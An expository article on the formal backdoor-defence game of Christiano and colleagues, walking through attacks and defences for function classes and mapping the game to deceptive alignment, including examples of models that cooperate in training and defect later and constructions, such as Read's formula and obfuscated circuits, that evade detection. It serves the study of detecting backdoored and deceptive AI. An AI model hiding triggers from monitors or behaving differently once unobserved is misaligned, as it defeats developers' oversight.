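First suppose the game is played in the proper order, so the attacker fixes f, with its 1 at some string a, before x* is drawn at random. Unless x* equals a, the only function in the class that differs from f at x* is the one with its 1 at x*. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 therefore catches the altered function seven times out of eight, and raises a false alarm on the original only when the ordinary input is a, which happens one time in eight. The defender wins with probability 7/8. For strings of 20 bits, the same rule fails less than once in a million games.

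Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker makes the original function output 1 only at x*, draws a random string r, and makes the altered function output 1 only at r. (If r equals x*, which happens one time in eight, the attacker keeps the altered function and moves the original's 1 to another random string.) A defender who receives the altered function sees a special string r and an input x*, both random and independent, so all 64 combinations are equally likely. They are also equally likely for a defender who receives the original with an ordinary input. The two cases look identical to the defender, so no method can win more than half the time, regardless of how long it computes or how long the strings are.

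The attacker has removed a backdoor instead of adding one. The original function behaved unusually at x*, and the altered function returns 0 there, as nearly every other function in the class does. Christiano and colleagues call this an extreme failure for the defender, given that the class has VC dimension 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one function.

Drawing the trigger too late would instead make the game too easy for the defender. If the attacker had to choose f* before x* was drawn, the two functions would disagree on the trigger with probability at most ε, so a defender who always accepted would win with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The trigger must be drawn after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses f*, so that the attacker can tailor f*, but not f, to the trigger.

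In this game, f counts as "normal" only because the attacker chose it without knowing x*, so any peculiarity it has is unlikely to occur at exactly that input. It does not have to be sensible or safe. If the defender receives the original f and a rare input on which it behaves oddly, the defender is supposed to accept, and an alarm counts as an error. Someone worried about a real model would probably want that alarm. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues express some hope that one of their defences could also detect "backdoors" in f itself, but this would not count as success under the definition.

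### From the game to deceptive alignment

The correspondence with deceptive alignment covers every part of the game:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs that occur in training |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates on every input |
| Altered function f* | A deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x* | An input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating |
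| Fraction ε | How often the two models would act differently in training |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Defender | Developers who monitor the model in use |

Some of these fit well. Developers can run a monitor alongside a deployed model, so it is fair to let the defender see the input. A small ε is also reasonable, because training corrects misbehaviour that occurs on training inputs. If the two models acted differently on 1% of those inputs, a million examples would include about ten thousand on which training could penalise the deceptive model. A deceptive model that gets through training must therefore act differently on almost none of them.

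Treating training as the attacker is a worst-case assumption, as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, one of the paper's four authors, said in a 2024 talk. A defence that works against every possible f* also works against whichever one training produces, provided the trigger arises the way it does in the game.

### The trigger of a deceptive model is not random

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails, because the situations in which a deceptive model misbehaves depend on how it reasons and what it encountered in training.

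*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, illustrates this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Its developers train it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the developers can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B on either of those runs, they change it so that it always goes to A afterwards, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, they leave it alone, and it can reach B on the remaining three runs. A robot that knows this will go to A twice and then to B. It switches on the third run because the developers can no longer modify it, so the timing is not random.

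Another mismatch is that if D consists of the training runs, the game could never draw the third run as a trigger, because that run has probability zero under D. Nor could it draw the day-50 input in Xu's example, where the system trains up to day 40 and attacks on day 50. One could widen D to include a few inputs that look like deployment, but if they made up one in a million, the trigger would be one of them in about one game in a million. Confidence is an average over triggers, so a defender could miss the altered function in all of those games and still have a nearly perfect record.

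How much this matters depends on how a defence wins. A learning-based defence relearns the function from random samples, which are unlikely to include a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a defence exploits the flaw in the analogy. They also find it unsatisfying because a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deceptive model and could do so again. The Alignment Research Center adds that methods which favour simple or general functions may also favour deception, if reasoning towards a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives. A mechanistic defence might fare better, though few exist even for the game. If it could detect the step by which a model concludes whether it is in training, it should still work when the model's own reasoning determines the trigger.

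Requiring the trigger to be random weakens proofs that the defender wins more than proofs that the defender loses. An attacker who may choose the trigger can still choose it at random, so if the attacker can win for some class of functions under the game's rules, the attacker can also win without the restriction. A class that is defendable in the game may be indefensible without the restriction, as the single-point functions are. This comparison applies to attackers who may pick any function in the class, not to ordinary training. An elaborate construction that defeats every fast defender is unlikely to arise by accident, though the Center thinks something loosely similar is much more plausible, given how poorly people understand the inner workings of trained networks.

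The game is also harder for the defender than reality in one respect, because the defender sees only the finished function, while the developers of a real model have the training data and can watch the model change as it learns. The Center proposes a version in which the defender can inspect the attacker's computation, much as developers can observe training. It also suggests limiting how much computation the attacker can use, or requiring that the original function be learned from a dataset. If the attacker can alter part of that dataset, this last version becomes the problem of data poisoning.

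Another of its proposals addresses the flaw directly by letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets some formal condition. Checking the condition would take a lot of computation, which could stand in for the careful reasoning by which a deceptive model works out that training is over.

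## Defence by relearning the function

The defender in the backdoor game lacks only one bit of information, the output of the original function f on the suspect input x′. If f(x′) differs from f′(x′), the output of the function the defender was given, then someone has altered the function. The defender can't look up f(x′), but f would give nearly all the random examples the same labels as f′ does. The defender can therefore relearn f from these labelled examples and evaluate the relearned function on x′.

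Christiano and colleagues prove that for a defender with unlimited computing time, no other defence beats this one by more than a constant factor. No real defender has unlimited time, but Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued in the 2024 talk that the case is still worth studying, because an algorithm that needs a lot of computation sometimes has an approximation that needs much less. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, approximates an optimal learner in this way.

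### The theorem

Let d be the VC dimension of the function class. The highest confidence with which any method can defend the class is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

The 1/2 is the probability of winning by guessing. Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large. The multiples come from the proof, which shows that some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and that no method can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If d and ε change as the inputs get longer, the best confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

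For a class with d = 100, the bounds are:

| ε | Win rate the proof guarantees | Win rate no method can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.505 |

The theorem settles almost nothing at ε = 0.001, because its two multiples differ by a factor of about 30. At ε = 0.01, the defender can do barely better than guess at random.

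### Predicting one value from a sample

The defence relies on a predictor that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. It takes m − 1 random examples of an unknown function in the class and predicts the function's value on one more random input. Its chance of error is at most d/m for every function in the class and every D.

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes how the predictor works. It puts the sample inputs and the new input together and lists every pattern of 0s and 1s that the class can produce on these m inputs. It then draws a line between any two patterns that differ at exactly one input. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that the lines can always be turned into arrows so that at most d arrows leave any pattern. The predictor fixes the arrows without looking at the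 labels. The labels of the sample inputs then leave either one possible pattern, which settles the prediction, or two patterns that differ only at the new input. If there are two, the predictor chooses the one that the arrow between them points to.

*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches a short proof of the error bound. When any one value of the true pattern on all m inputs is hidden, the predictor gets it wrong only if the arrow at that input leads away from the true pattern. At most d arrows do, so the predictor is wrong for at most d of the m inputs. All m inputs are independent draws from D, so the new input is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance of an error is at most d/m.

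For the single-point functions, d is 1. If there are more than m strings, the possible patterns on m inputs are all 0s or 0s with a single 1, so the lines form a star with the all-zero pattern at its centre. If every arrow points to the centre, one arrow leaves each of the other patterns and none leaves the centre. The predictor then answers 0 on every input it hasn't seen, and is wrong only if the new input is the special point.

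### Small samples and many votes

The full defence has four steps:

1. Draw m − 1 examples labelled by f′, where m is the first whole number above 1/(5ε).
2. Use the predictor to predict the value at x′.
3. Repeat with fresh examples until there are r predictions, which count as votes.
4. Reject if more than half of the votes differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, m is 20,001, so each vote uses 20,000 examples.

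Suppose first that the defender holds the original function and an ordinary input. Every label is correct, and each vote is wrong with probability at most 100/20,001, or about 0.5%. The votes are not independent, because they all concern the same x′, which may be hard to predict from any sample. But if at most 0.5% of the votes are wrong on average, then by Markov's inequality more than half are wrong in at most 1% of games, so the defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

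Now suppose the defender holds the altered function and the trigger. A sample is contaminated if it includes an input on which f and f* disagree, because the predictor then learns from a false label. Each example carries a risk of at most 0.00001, so at most 20% of samples are contaminated. The predictor may also fail on x* even with correct labels, as before. For half of the votes to be wrong, either a quarter of the samples must be contaminated or a quarter of the votes must be ordinary prediction errors.

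Because the samples are independent, when the expected share of contaminated ones is at most 20%, the chance that the actual share reaches 25% is at most e^(−r/200), where r is the number of votes. For 3,000 votes, this is about three in ten million. Ordinary errors reach a quarter of the votes in at most 2% of games, again by Markov's inequality. The defender therefore misses the altered function at most about 2% of the time. Each case comes up in half of the games, so the win rate is at least 0.985.

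This argument works only if the trigger is drawn at random from D before the attacker chooses f*. The predictor would then rarely fail on the trigger if the labels were correct. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the predictor fails even with correct labels.

A single vote gives a much weaker guarantee. With a million examples and an altered function that disagrees as often as it is allowed to, the sample would almost certainly contain false labels. It might also contain the trigger, in which case the relearned function would reproduce the backdoor. With 1,000 examples, the risk of contamination drops to 1%, but the bound on prediction errors rises to 10%. The best compromise is about 4,500 examples, which guarantees a win rate of about 0.955. The bound on the chance of losing is about √(2dε) for a single vote, compared with 15dε for many votes. Making ε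 a hundred times smaller therefore lowers the single-vote bound only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for many votes.

Voting also protects against unlucky samples, which can occur without any attacker. Aden-Ali and colleagues study functions that equal 1 on at most one input, and construct a version of the predictor whose average error is within the theoretical bound. Yet when each sample contains 20,000 distinct inputs out of 40,000, at least one sample in about 40,000 makes this predictor wrong on every input outside the sample. When thousands of independent samples vote, the others outvote such a sample. Extra votes can't help with an input that is hard to predict from any sample, so they don't remove the terms proportional to d/m.

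Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting scheme from a defence against corrupted training data that Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues presented in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022).

The sample size grows in proportion to the VC dimension d, and a guarantee of 0.985 takes 200 examples per vote for each unit of d. If a neural network's VC dimension is about equal to its number of parameters, a network with a billion parameters would need 200 billion examples for each of several thousand votes. The Alignment Research Center notes that bounds of this kind are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from less data than the bounds require, which would also help a defence that uses learning.

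### The attack on a shattered set

A flexible class with VC dimension d has a set of d inputs, called a shattered set, on which it can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. A function's value at one of these inputs can't be inferred from its values at the others, so the attacker can use the set to impose a loss proportional to dε on any method.

Let d be 100 and ε be 0.01. The attacker chooses a D that gives probability 0.01 to each of the 100 inputs in a shattered set, and picks one of them, s. The original function is 0 at s, and the attacker sets its value on each of the other 99 inputs by tossing a fair coin. If the trigger is one of the 99, the attacker makes f* by reversing only the value at the trigger. The two functions then differ only at the trigger, which has probability 0.01, so f* is ε-valid.

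A defender sees the results of 99 fair coin tosses whether they hold f and an ordinary input from the 99 or f* and its trigger, because turning over a fair coin leaves it equally likely to show either side. The full description of the function doesn't help, since the attacker has one fixed function ready for each pattern. No method can win more than half of these games. If s is drawn, which has probability 0.01, the attacker makes no change, and a defender who accepts is sure to win. The defender's best overall chance of winning is therefore 0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505.

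The rules require the attacker to choose a particular f rather than choose one at random. But if a method wins 50.5% of games on average over all 2⁹⁹ patterns, it must win at most 50.5% on at least one of them. The attacker knows the method and can choose that pattern.

For a smaller ε, the attack still works but rarely applies, because the attacker can give each of the 99 inputs a probability of only ε and has to put the rest on s. At ε = 0.00001, the 99 inputs together have probability 0.00099, so the defender loses about one game in 2,000. For any d, the same calculation bounds the defender's probability of winning by 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

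### Resampling a nearby function

In an appendix to the full version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues describe a defence in which the defender looks at what other functions close to f′ output on x′, without relearning the function or taking a vote. The defender does this because they know that f′ is close to the original but don't trust its value on any particular input.

Write |h − f′| for the fraction of inputs from D on which the functions h and f′ disagree. The defender starts with prior weights P(h) on the functions in the class, and then draws one function at random, with probabilities proportional to

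P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|)

The defender accepts if h(x′) equals f′(x′) and rejects otherwise. Physicists call a distribution of this exponential form a Boltzmann distribution. A larger m concentrates the distribution more tightly around f′. The number m resembles a sample size, because exp(−m|h − f′|) is roughly the probability that h and f′ agree on m random examples.

The defence works because replacing f with f* has only a limited effect on the distribution. The two functions disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the distances from h to each of them differ by at most ε. Each function's exponential weight therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(mε), and so does the sum that turns the weights into probabilities. As a result, no function becomes more than exp(2mε) times as likely. If functions drawn near f have the wrong value at x* with probability q, functions drawn near f* have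 it with probability at most exp(2mε) · q. For m = 1/ε, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

One draw is enough when the defender resamples, because the alteration only multiplies a chance of error that is already small. If the defender relearns the function instead, false labels can increase the chance of error by as much as mε, and it takes many votes to remove that increase.

How small it is depends on the prior weights. One suitable choice is to draw m random inputs, pick uniformly at random one of the labellings that the class can produce on them, and take any function with that labelling. A class of low VC dimension d can produce only a tiny share of all possible labellings. For d = 100 and m = 100,000, it can produce fewer than 10³⁴⁴ out of about 10³⁰¹⁰³. The labelling that matches f therefore gets enough weight for the exponential to pick out functions close to f.

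With these weights, resampling wins with probability at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))) when ε is at most 1/(2d). Here O means "at most a constant times". This bound has an extra logarithmic factor compared with the bound for voting, which is about 7 for d = 100 and ε = 0.00001. Christiano and colleagues also show that this line of proof can't remove the logarithm for every class.

The guarantee covers the worst f in the class, but the defender can also check how reliable the method is for a particular function by drawing functions near f′ and measuring how often they disagree with f′. If they seldom do, then functions drawn near the original seldom disagree with the original either.

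### From fast learning to fast defence

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor has to search for a suitable set of arrows, which takes exponential time. But the voting argument works with any predictor that is rarely wrong, so a fast learning algorithm can serve instead.

A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a defender running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit on ε is necessary because, when ε is large, the attack on a shattered set succeeds against any defender, regardless of its running time.

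Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. For a given δ, the defender runs the learner with both its error and its chance of failure set to δ/12, so the learned function is wrong on a fresh input with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6. Because the learner runs in polynomial time, it uses m − 1 examples, where m is bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/δ. If ε is below 1/(5m), at most a fifth of the samples are contaminated on average. The defender takes slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, so the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is below δ.

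The rest of the calculation is the same as before. A false alarm has probability at most 2 · δ/6 = δ/3, and a miss has probability below 4 · δ/6 + δ = 5δ/3. Each case comes up half the time, so the defender loses with probability below (δ/3 + 5δ/3)/2 = δ. The number of votes, the sample size and the learner's running time are all polynomial in n and 1/δ, so the defence's total running time is too.

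For the single-point functions with δ = 0.06, the learner's error and chance of failure are both 0.005. A simple learner that looks for the special point among its examples achieves this with 1,100 examples. The defender needs 563 votes, or about 620,000 examples in total, and wins at least 94% of games whenever ε is below about 0.00018. These numbers don't depend on the length of the strings.

The converse fails, because some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently PAC learnable.

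### Relearning a deceptive model

These results initially seem encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε, which training keeps small, is probably much smaller than 1/d. With ten training examples per parameter, training would have about ten chances to correct a deceptive model that acted differently from a cooperative one on a fraction 1/d of inputs. If ε is small enough, the theorem guarantees that a defence exists.

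But the guarantee covers only random triggers. In Xu's example of the system that attacks on day 50, every example the defender draws from D shows good behaviour from the first 40 days. Each vote comes from a new model that has learned from these examples and must now act on day 50. The deceptive system came from similar training, and if such training usually produces deceptive models, most of the votes will also be for attacking, so the defender will accept the system's output. More votes won't help, because they go wrong for the same reason.

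Christiano and colleagues raise this objection and add that developers would have to use a fast approximation, since the exact method takes exponential time. The objection is strongest if training reliably leads to deception. If deception arose by chance in one training run in twenty, most of the new models would cooperate on day 50, and their votes would expose the deceptive one.

Christiano and colleagues consider resampling more promising. It takes one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and developers might approximate it by making small random changes to the model's parameters, without training anything from scratch. Christiano and colleagues also hope that these approximations would depend more on how the model computes its output. The proof doesn't cover them, because it measures the difference between two functions by the fraction of inputs on which they disagree, not by how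 much their parameters differ.

Resampling also depends less on the trigger being random, because the factor exp(2mε) applies to every input, including one that the attacker chooses after seeing f. But the method still needs most functions near f to have the right value on the trigger, and the proof establishes this only on average over D. Whether most of them have the right value on day 50 depends on the prior weights. If the weights favour deceptive models, as the Center fears, most functions near either a cooperative or a deceptive model would attack on day 50. A defender who drew one of these attacking functions would accept the deceptive model and reject the cooperative one.

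## Defence by inspecting the computation: decision trees and formulas

Relearning uses the suspect function only as a source of labelled examples, although the defender has its complete description. For some function classes, the defender can win just by reading the description, which is much faster than learning.

### Random functions

Christiano and colleagues first show this with a class of random functions. The class can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, with each cell filled by a fair coin toss. Each column is an input, and each row is a function named by an n-bit key. For n = 20, the table has about a million rows and a million columns.

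The defender can win by accepting every time. For n = 20, any two rows disagree in about half of the columns, to within a few thousand columns. An altered function is therefore never ε-valid when D is uniform, so the attacker has no useful move. Choosing a D that covers only a few inputs doesn't help the attacker, because each of those inputs then has a probability above ε and can't be a trigger. The proof requires ε to be smaller than δ divided by a power of n.

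A fast learner cannot learn this class, because the value at an unseen input is an independent random bit. Christiano and colleagues prove this by counting hypotheses. For n = 20, a learner that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps, or about 3,300, can write down at most about 10¹⁰⁰¹ hypotheses. The chance that any given hypothesis is wrong on at most a quarter of the inputs is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰, so almost certainly none of them is that accurate. If the learner can consult the table, the key is a correct hypothesis, and forty examples would almost certainly identify it. But the table has no pattern to guide the search, so the learner can do no better than try the keys one at a time, which takes exponential time.

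We learn little about detection from a defence that wins because the attacker can't move. In a second version of the class, each function consists of a row of the table, one special input, and the value to return there. On every other input, the function returns the row's value. If D is uniform, the attacker can now always move by making the trigger the special input and reversing the value there. The altered function differs from the original only at the trigger and perhaps at the original's special input, so at most two of the 2ⁿ inputs are affected.

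The defender reads the special input from the description and rejects if it is the input in hand. For n = 20, this raises a false alarm about once in a million games. It can miss an altered function only if the trigger happens to be the original's own special input, which is just as rare. (If D isn't uniform, the defender also has to sample from D to check that the special input is rare enough to be a valid trigger.)

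Christiano and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived. The description of every function includes the one input where tampering could have occurred, so the defender only has to check that input. The functions are also impractical, since for n = 100 the table has about 10⁶⁰ cells. The proof avoids this problem by giving every program access to a "random oracle", an imaginary device that returns a fixed random bit for each string.

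### Rejecting deep leaves

Decision trees are a more natural class. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branching left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1. The branch determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

Christiano and colleagues prove that when D is uniform, a simple rule defends the trees with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n. The defender runs the tree on the suspect input and finds the depth of the leaf it reaches, which is the number of different bits the tree reads along the way. The defender rejects if 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s, and accepts otherwise. If ε is below δ²/s², the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

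Suppose the inputs have 40 bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and δ is 0.01. Then δ/s is 0.00001, and ε must be below 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2⁻¹⁶ is about 0.000015 and 2⁻¹⁷ is about 0.0000076, the defender rejects at depth 17 or more.

Clean inputs rarely reach leaves that deep. An input reaches a leaf at depth k only if k particular bits have the right values, which is true of a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs. A leaf at depth 17 or more therefore receives at most 0.00076% of inputs. The tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.76%.

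With a valid backdoor, on the other hand, the trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf in the altered tree. The trigger is a random input, so with probability at least 99.24% it reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the original tree. Let k be the depth of the leaf it reaches in the altered tree. Each leaf has a fixed output and the two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. An input reaches both leaves if it matches the trigger at the bits tested along the two paths. There are at most 16 + k such bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(16+k) of all inputs reach both leaves. The rules allow the trees to disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2⁻³³ is larger than 10⁻¹⁰, 16 + k must be at least 34. So k is at least 18, and the defender rejects.

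Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree. To change the output on the trigger without changing it on too many other inputs, the attacker can replace the leaf with a chain of 24 tests. Each test compares one more bit of the input with the corresponding bit of the trigger, and the tree returns the old output if they don't match. Only inputs that pass all 24 tests get the new output, and they get it at depth 34.

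The check takes one evaluation of the tree and uses no examples, whereas algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples or queries at least proportional to n. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can efficiently learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. A fast algorithm does exist if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their values, and a defender who has the tree can compute those values. Relearning therefore also defends this class in polynomial time. The theorem shows that defence can be much faster than learning, but it doesn't show that a class can be defended if it can't be learned.

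Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it exploits how the function computes its output on the given input. The depth check is mechanistic in this sense, and it never runs the tree on any other input. It does for decision trees what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do for models in general. In a decision tree, though, an unusual mechanism has an exact meaning, namely a leaf that few inputs reach.

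### The role of chance and of uniform inputs

The proof uses the random trigger only to ensure that the trigger reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. An attacker who could choose the trigger would start with a tree that has a leaf at depth 34 and pick an input that reaches it. The attacker would then remove the last 24 tests on that path, so that the trigger gets the same output as its neighbours. The trigger would now reach a leaf at depth 10, and the defender would accept.

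The assumption that inputs are uniform matters more. Suppose the inputs have 1,001 bits. The first bit is a fair coin toss and the rest are copies of it, except for one randomly chosen copy that is wrong. The original tree reads the first bit and returns it. Given a trigger, the attacker finds the wrong copy in it and builds a tree that reads and returns that bit. The two trees disagree only when this copy is wrong, which happens on one input in a thousand. Both trees have two leaves, each at depth 1, and each leaf receives half of all inputs. With δ = 0.1 and s = 2, the theorem would allow any ε below 0.0025, but the depth check accepts every time, so the defender wins only half of these games.

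Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast checks exist for other functions that are constant on large pieces of the input space, perhaps even when D is not uniform. Such a check would have to use more than the number of inputs that reach a leaf.

This extension is more interesting because of a recent result. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proved that, under a common cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees with at most n leaves for every D. The assumption is that even algorithms given a large but subexponential amount of time can't solve learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random numbers.

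The proof, which Vardi developed with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, shows how to use a fast learner for small decision trees to break public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits to make labelled examples, each a ciphertext paired with its bit. Decryption with the secret key is the function that maps each ciphertext to its label. Vardi expands each ciphertext into large tables of possible intermediate results, so that decryption reads only a few entries and fits into a small tree. A fast learner for small trees could then predict the bits in new ciphertexts without the secret key.

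The defender in the backdoor game doesn't face this obstacle, because it receives the tree itself, which contains the information the learner lacks. If someone found a fast defence for small trees that works for every D, then under the LWE assumption small trees would be a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Current results don't establish this separation, because the depth check covers only uniform inputs, for which Vardi lists the hardness of learning as an open question.

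### A backdoor made of common patterns

The depth check has an obvious counterpart for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. A defender could run the formula on the suspect input, record the pair of values entering each gate, and reject the input if any gate's pair would be very rare on a random input.

Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper. In the version for four bits, the original function returns x₃x₄, where writing two bits side by side means AND. With ∨ for OR, the altered function is

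((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

The two functions disagree only on the input 1110. The original returns 0 there, because x₄ is 0, while the altered function returns 1. The six gates of the altered formula receive these pairs on the trigger:

| Gate | Pair on the trigger | Share of all inputs with this pair |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g₂ = x₁ OR g₁ | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| g₃ = g₂ AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
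| g₄ = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g₅ = g₃ OR g₄ | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| g₆ = g₅ AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

The trigger is one input out of 16, but every pair that a gate receives occurs on at least a quarter of inputs. This gap widens as the input gets longer, because the formula repeats the same three gates for each additional bit. With 21 bits, the formula has 57 gates and the trigger is one input in about two million. Each gate still receives every possible pair on at least an eighth of inputs, so the defender sees nothing unusual.

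The trick works because the same intermediate value can arise in two ways. The formula passes a running result from one group of three gates to the next. If the last bit of the input is 1, each group replaces the running result with the newest bit, which is 1 half the time. If the last bit is 0, each group keeps the running result at 1 only if the newest bit is also 1, so it stays at 1 to the end only if every other bit is 1. By the end of the 21-bit formula, the running result is 1 on about a quarter of inputs, and the last bit is 1 on nearly all of them. On the trigger, the running result is 1 because the last bit is 0 and every other bit is 1. This is a small instance of the original problem, in which a normal-looking value has an abnormal cause. A gate receives the same 1 in both cases, so a detector that examines one gate at a time can't distinguish them.

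Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor. Multiplying out the brackets in the four-bit version gives

x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃

The middle term is redundant because the last term is 1 whenever the middle term is 1. This leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, the original function plus one extra term. With 21 bits, the extra term is the AND of the first 20, which is 1 on only about one input in a million. It is 1 on the trigger, so the gates that compute it receive a very rare pair and the check now rejects.

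Christiano and colleagues take this as a hint that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them. But multiplying everything out can't be the general method. A formula that joins 30 brackets by AND, each containing two different bits joined by OR, has 60 bits and 59 gates, but multiplying it out produces 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion. Another option is to check pairs of values from different parts of the formula for unusual combinations. This would catch Read's backdoor, because a running result of 1 late in the formula almost never occurs with a last bit of 0. An attacker who knew of this check could presumably look for a formula in which only combinations of three or more values are unusual.

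### A deceptive decision tree

A mechanistic defence doesn't train a new model, so it escapes the objection that relearning may simply produce another deceptive one.

Suppose the system in Xu's example, which behaves well until day 50 and then attacks, were a decision tree that tests the date near its root. No input from the first 40 days would take the branch for day 50 and later. A defender who records which leaves the trusted inputs reach would notice on day 50 that the tree had entered a new branch, even if its output looked harmless. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the trusted inputs are not uniform and the trigger is not random. The defence would also raise an alarm if the new branch did something sensible, much as the test for the vault flags a new way of stopping a thief.

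The theorem relies less on the trigger being random than the guarantee for relearning does, since that guarantee is only an average over random triggers. With the numbers above, if the original tree handles an input at depth 16 or less, then every ε-valid tree that gives the opposite output on that input must do so at depth 18 or more. This holds for each such input, whether it was chosen by chance or by an opponent.

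A trained network has no leaves to count, so a defender would need another way to recognise an unusual mechanism. Christiano and colleagues hope that the mechanism a deceptive model uses to detect whether it is in training is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. But Xu's system checks the date every time it acts, so the check is always active and only its result changes on day 50. A defence would have to detect the new result or its effects. The Alignment Research Center has said it would especially like to see further work on whether mechanistic defences exist.

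### Open questions

The example with random functions needs either a random oracle or an impossibly large table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. Anyone with a short key can compute such a function quickly, but no fast program without the key can distinguish it from a random one. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A class built from pseudorandom functions would be quick to evaluate, but no fast algorithm could learn it, because predicting new values would distinguish the function from a random one.

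Showing that the class is defendable is harder. In a random table, every two rows differ on about half of the inputs, but two keys of a pseudorandom function might produce almost the same function. The definition only requires that a function with a randomly chosen key look random, whereas the attacker can choose any keys in the class. For example, a pseudorandom function can be built so that part of the key specifies a single input where the output is flipped. The function still looks random to anyone without the key, but every function in the class now has others nearly identical to it, and the attacker can switch between them. Christiano and colleagues think that adapting their proof might not be too difficult. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture.

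Even with a proof, the class would still be artificial. Christiano and colleagues see finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as a central challenge. Vardi's result now makes small decision trees with arbitrary D a candidate. The main other candidate is the class of polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. A circuit is a network of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input bit to the output. In this class, the depth grows only in proportion to log n. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, and Read's example is one such formula.

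Fast algorithms can't learn this class if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing one means recovering x from a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and the remainder when x³ is divided by N. Whether a fast defender can protect the class under reasonable assumptions of this kind also appears to be open as of early December 2026. Read's example rules out only the simplest check for rare pairs at individual gates. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can protect polynomial-size circuits of unrestricted depth, because an attacker can hide how they work.

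## Obfuscated circuits: a class no fast defender can protect

An attacker can try to make the function unreadable to a defender who inspects it. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, this defeats every fast defender when the function class is polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that a fast program can obfuscate any circuit, rewriting it to hide its workings without changing its behavior.

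For any fixed c > 0, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a win rate of 1/2 + 1/nᶜ once the inputs are long enough, so a fast defender can do little better than guess. The attacker changes the function on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. Under the definition of "efficiently defendable", the defender can require ε to be below one over some polynomial, but the attack still qualifies for large n because 2⁻ⁿ eventually drops below every such limit.

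The one-way function assumption gives the attacker a function that nobody can learn quickly from examples, and the obfuscation assumption prevents the defender from finding the answer by inspecting the circuit.

### Coin tosses from a short key

In the attack on a shattered set, the original function's values are fair coin tosses, so the defender can't detect that one has been reversed. But in a function class of VC dimension d, at most d values can be truly random in this way. A pseudorandom function avoids this limit, because an n-bit key determines 2ⁿ values that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses without the key.

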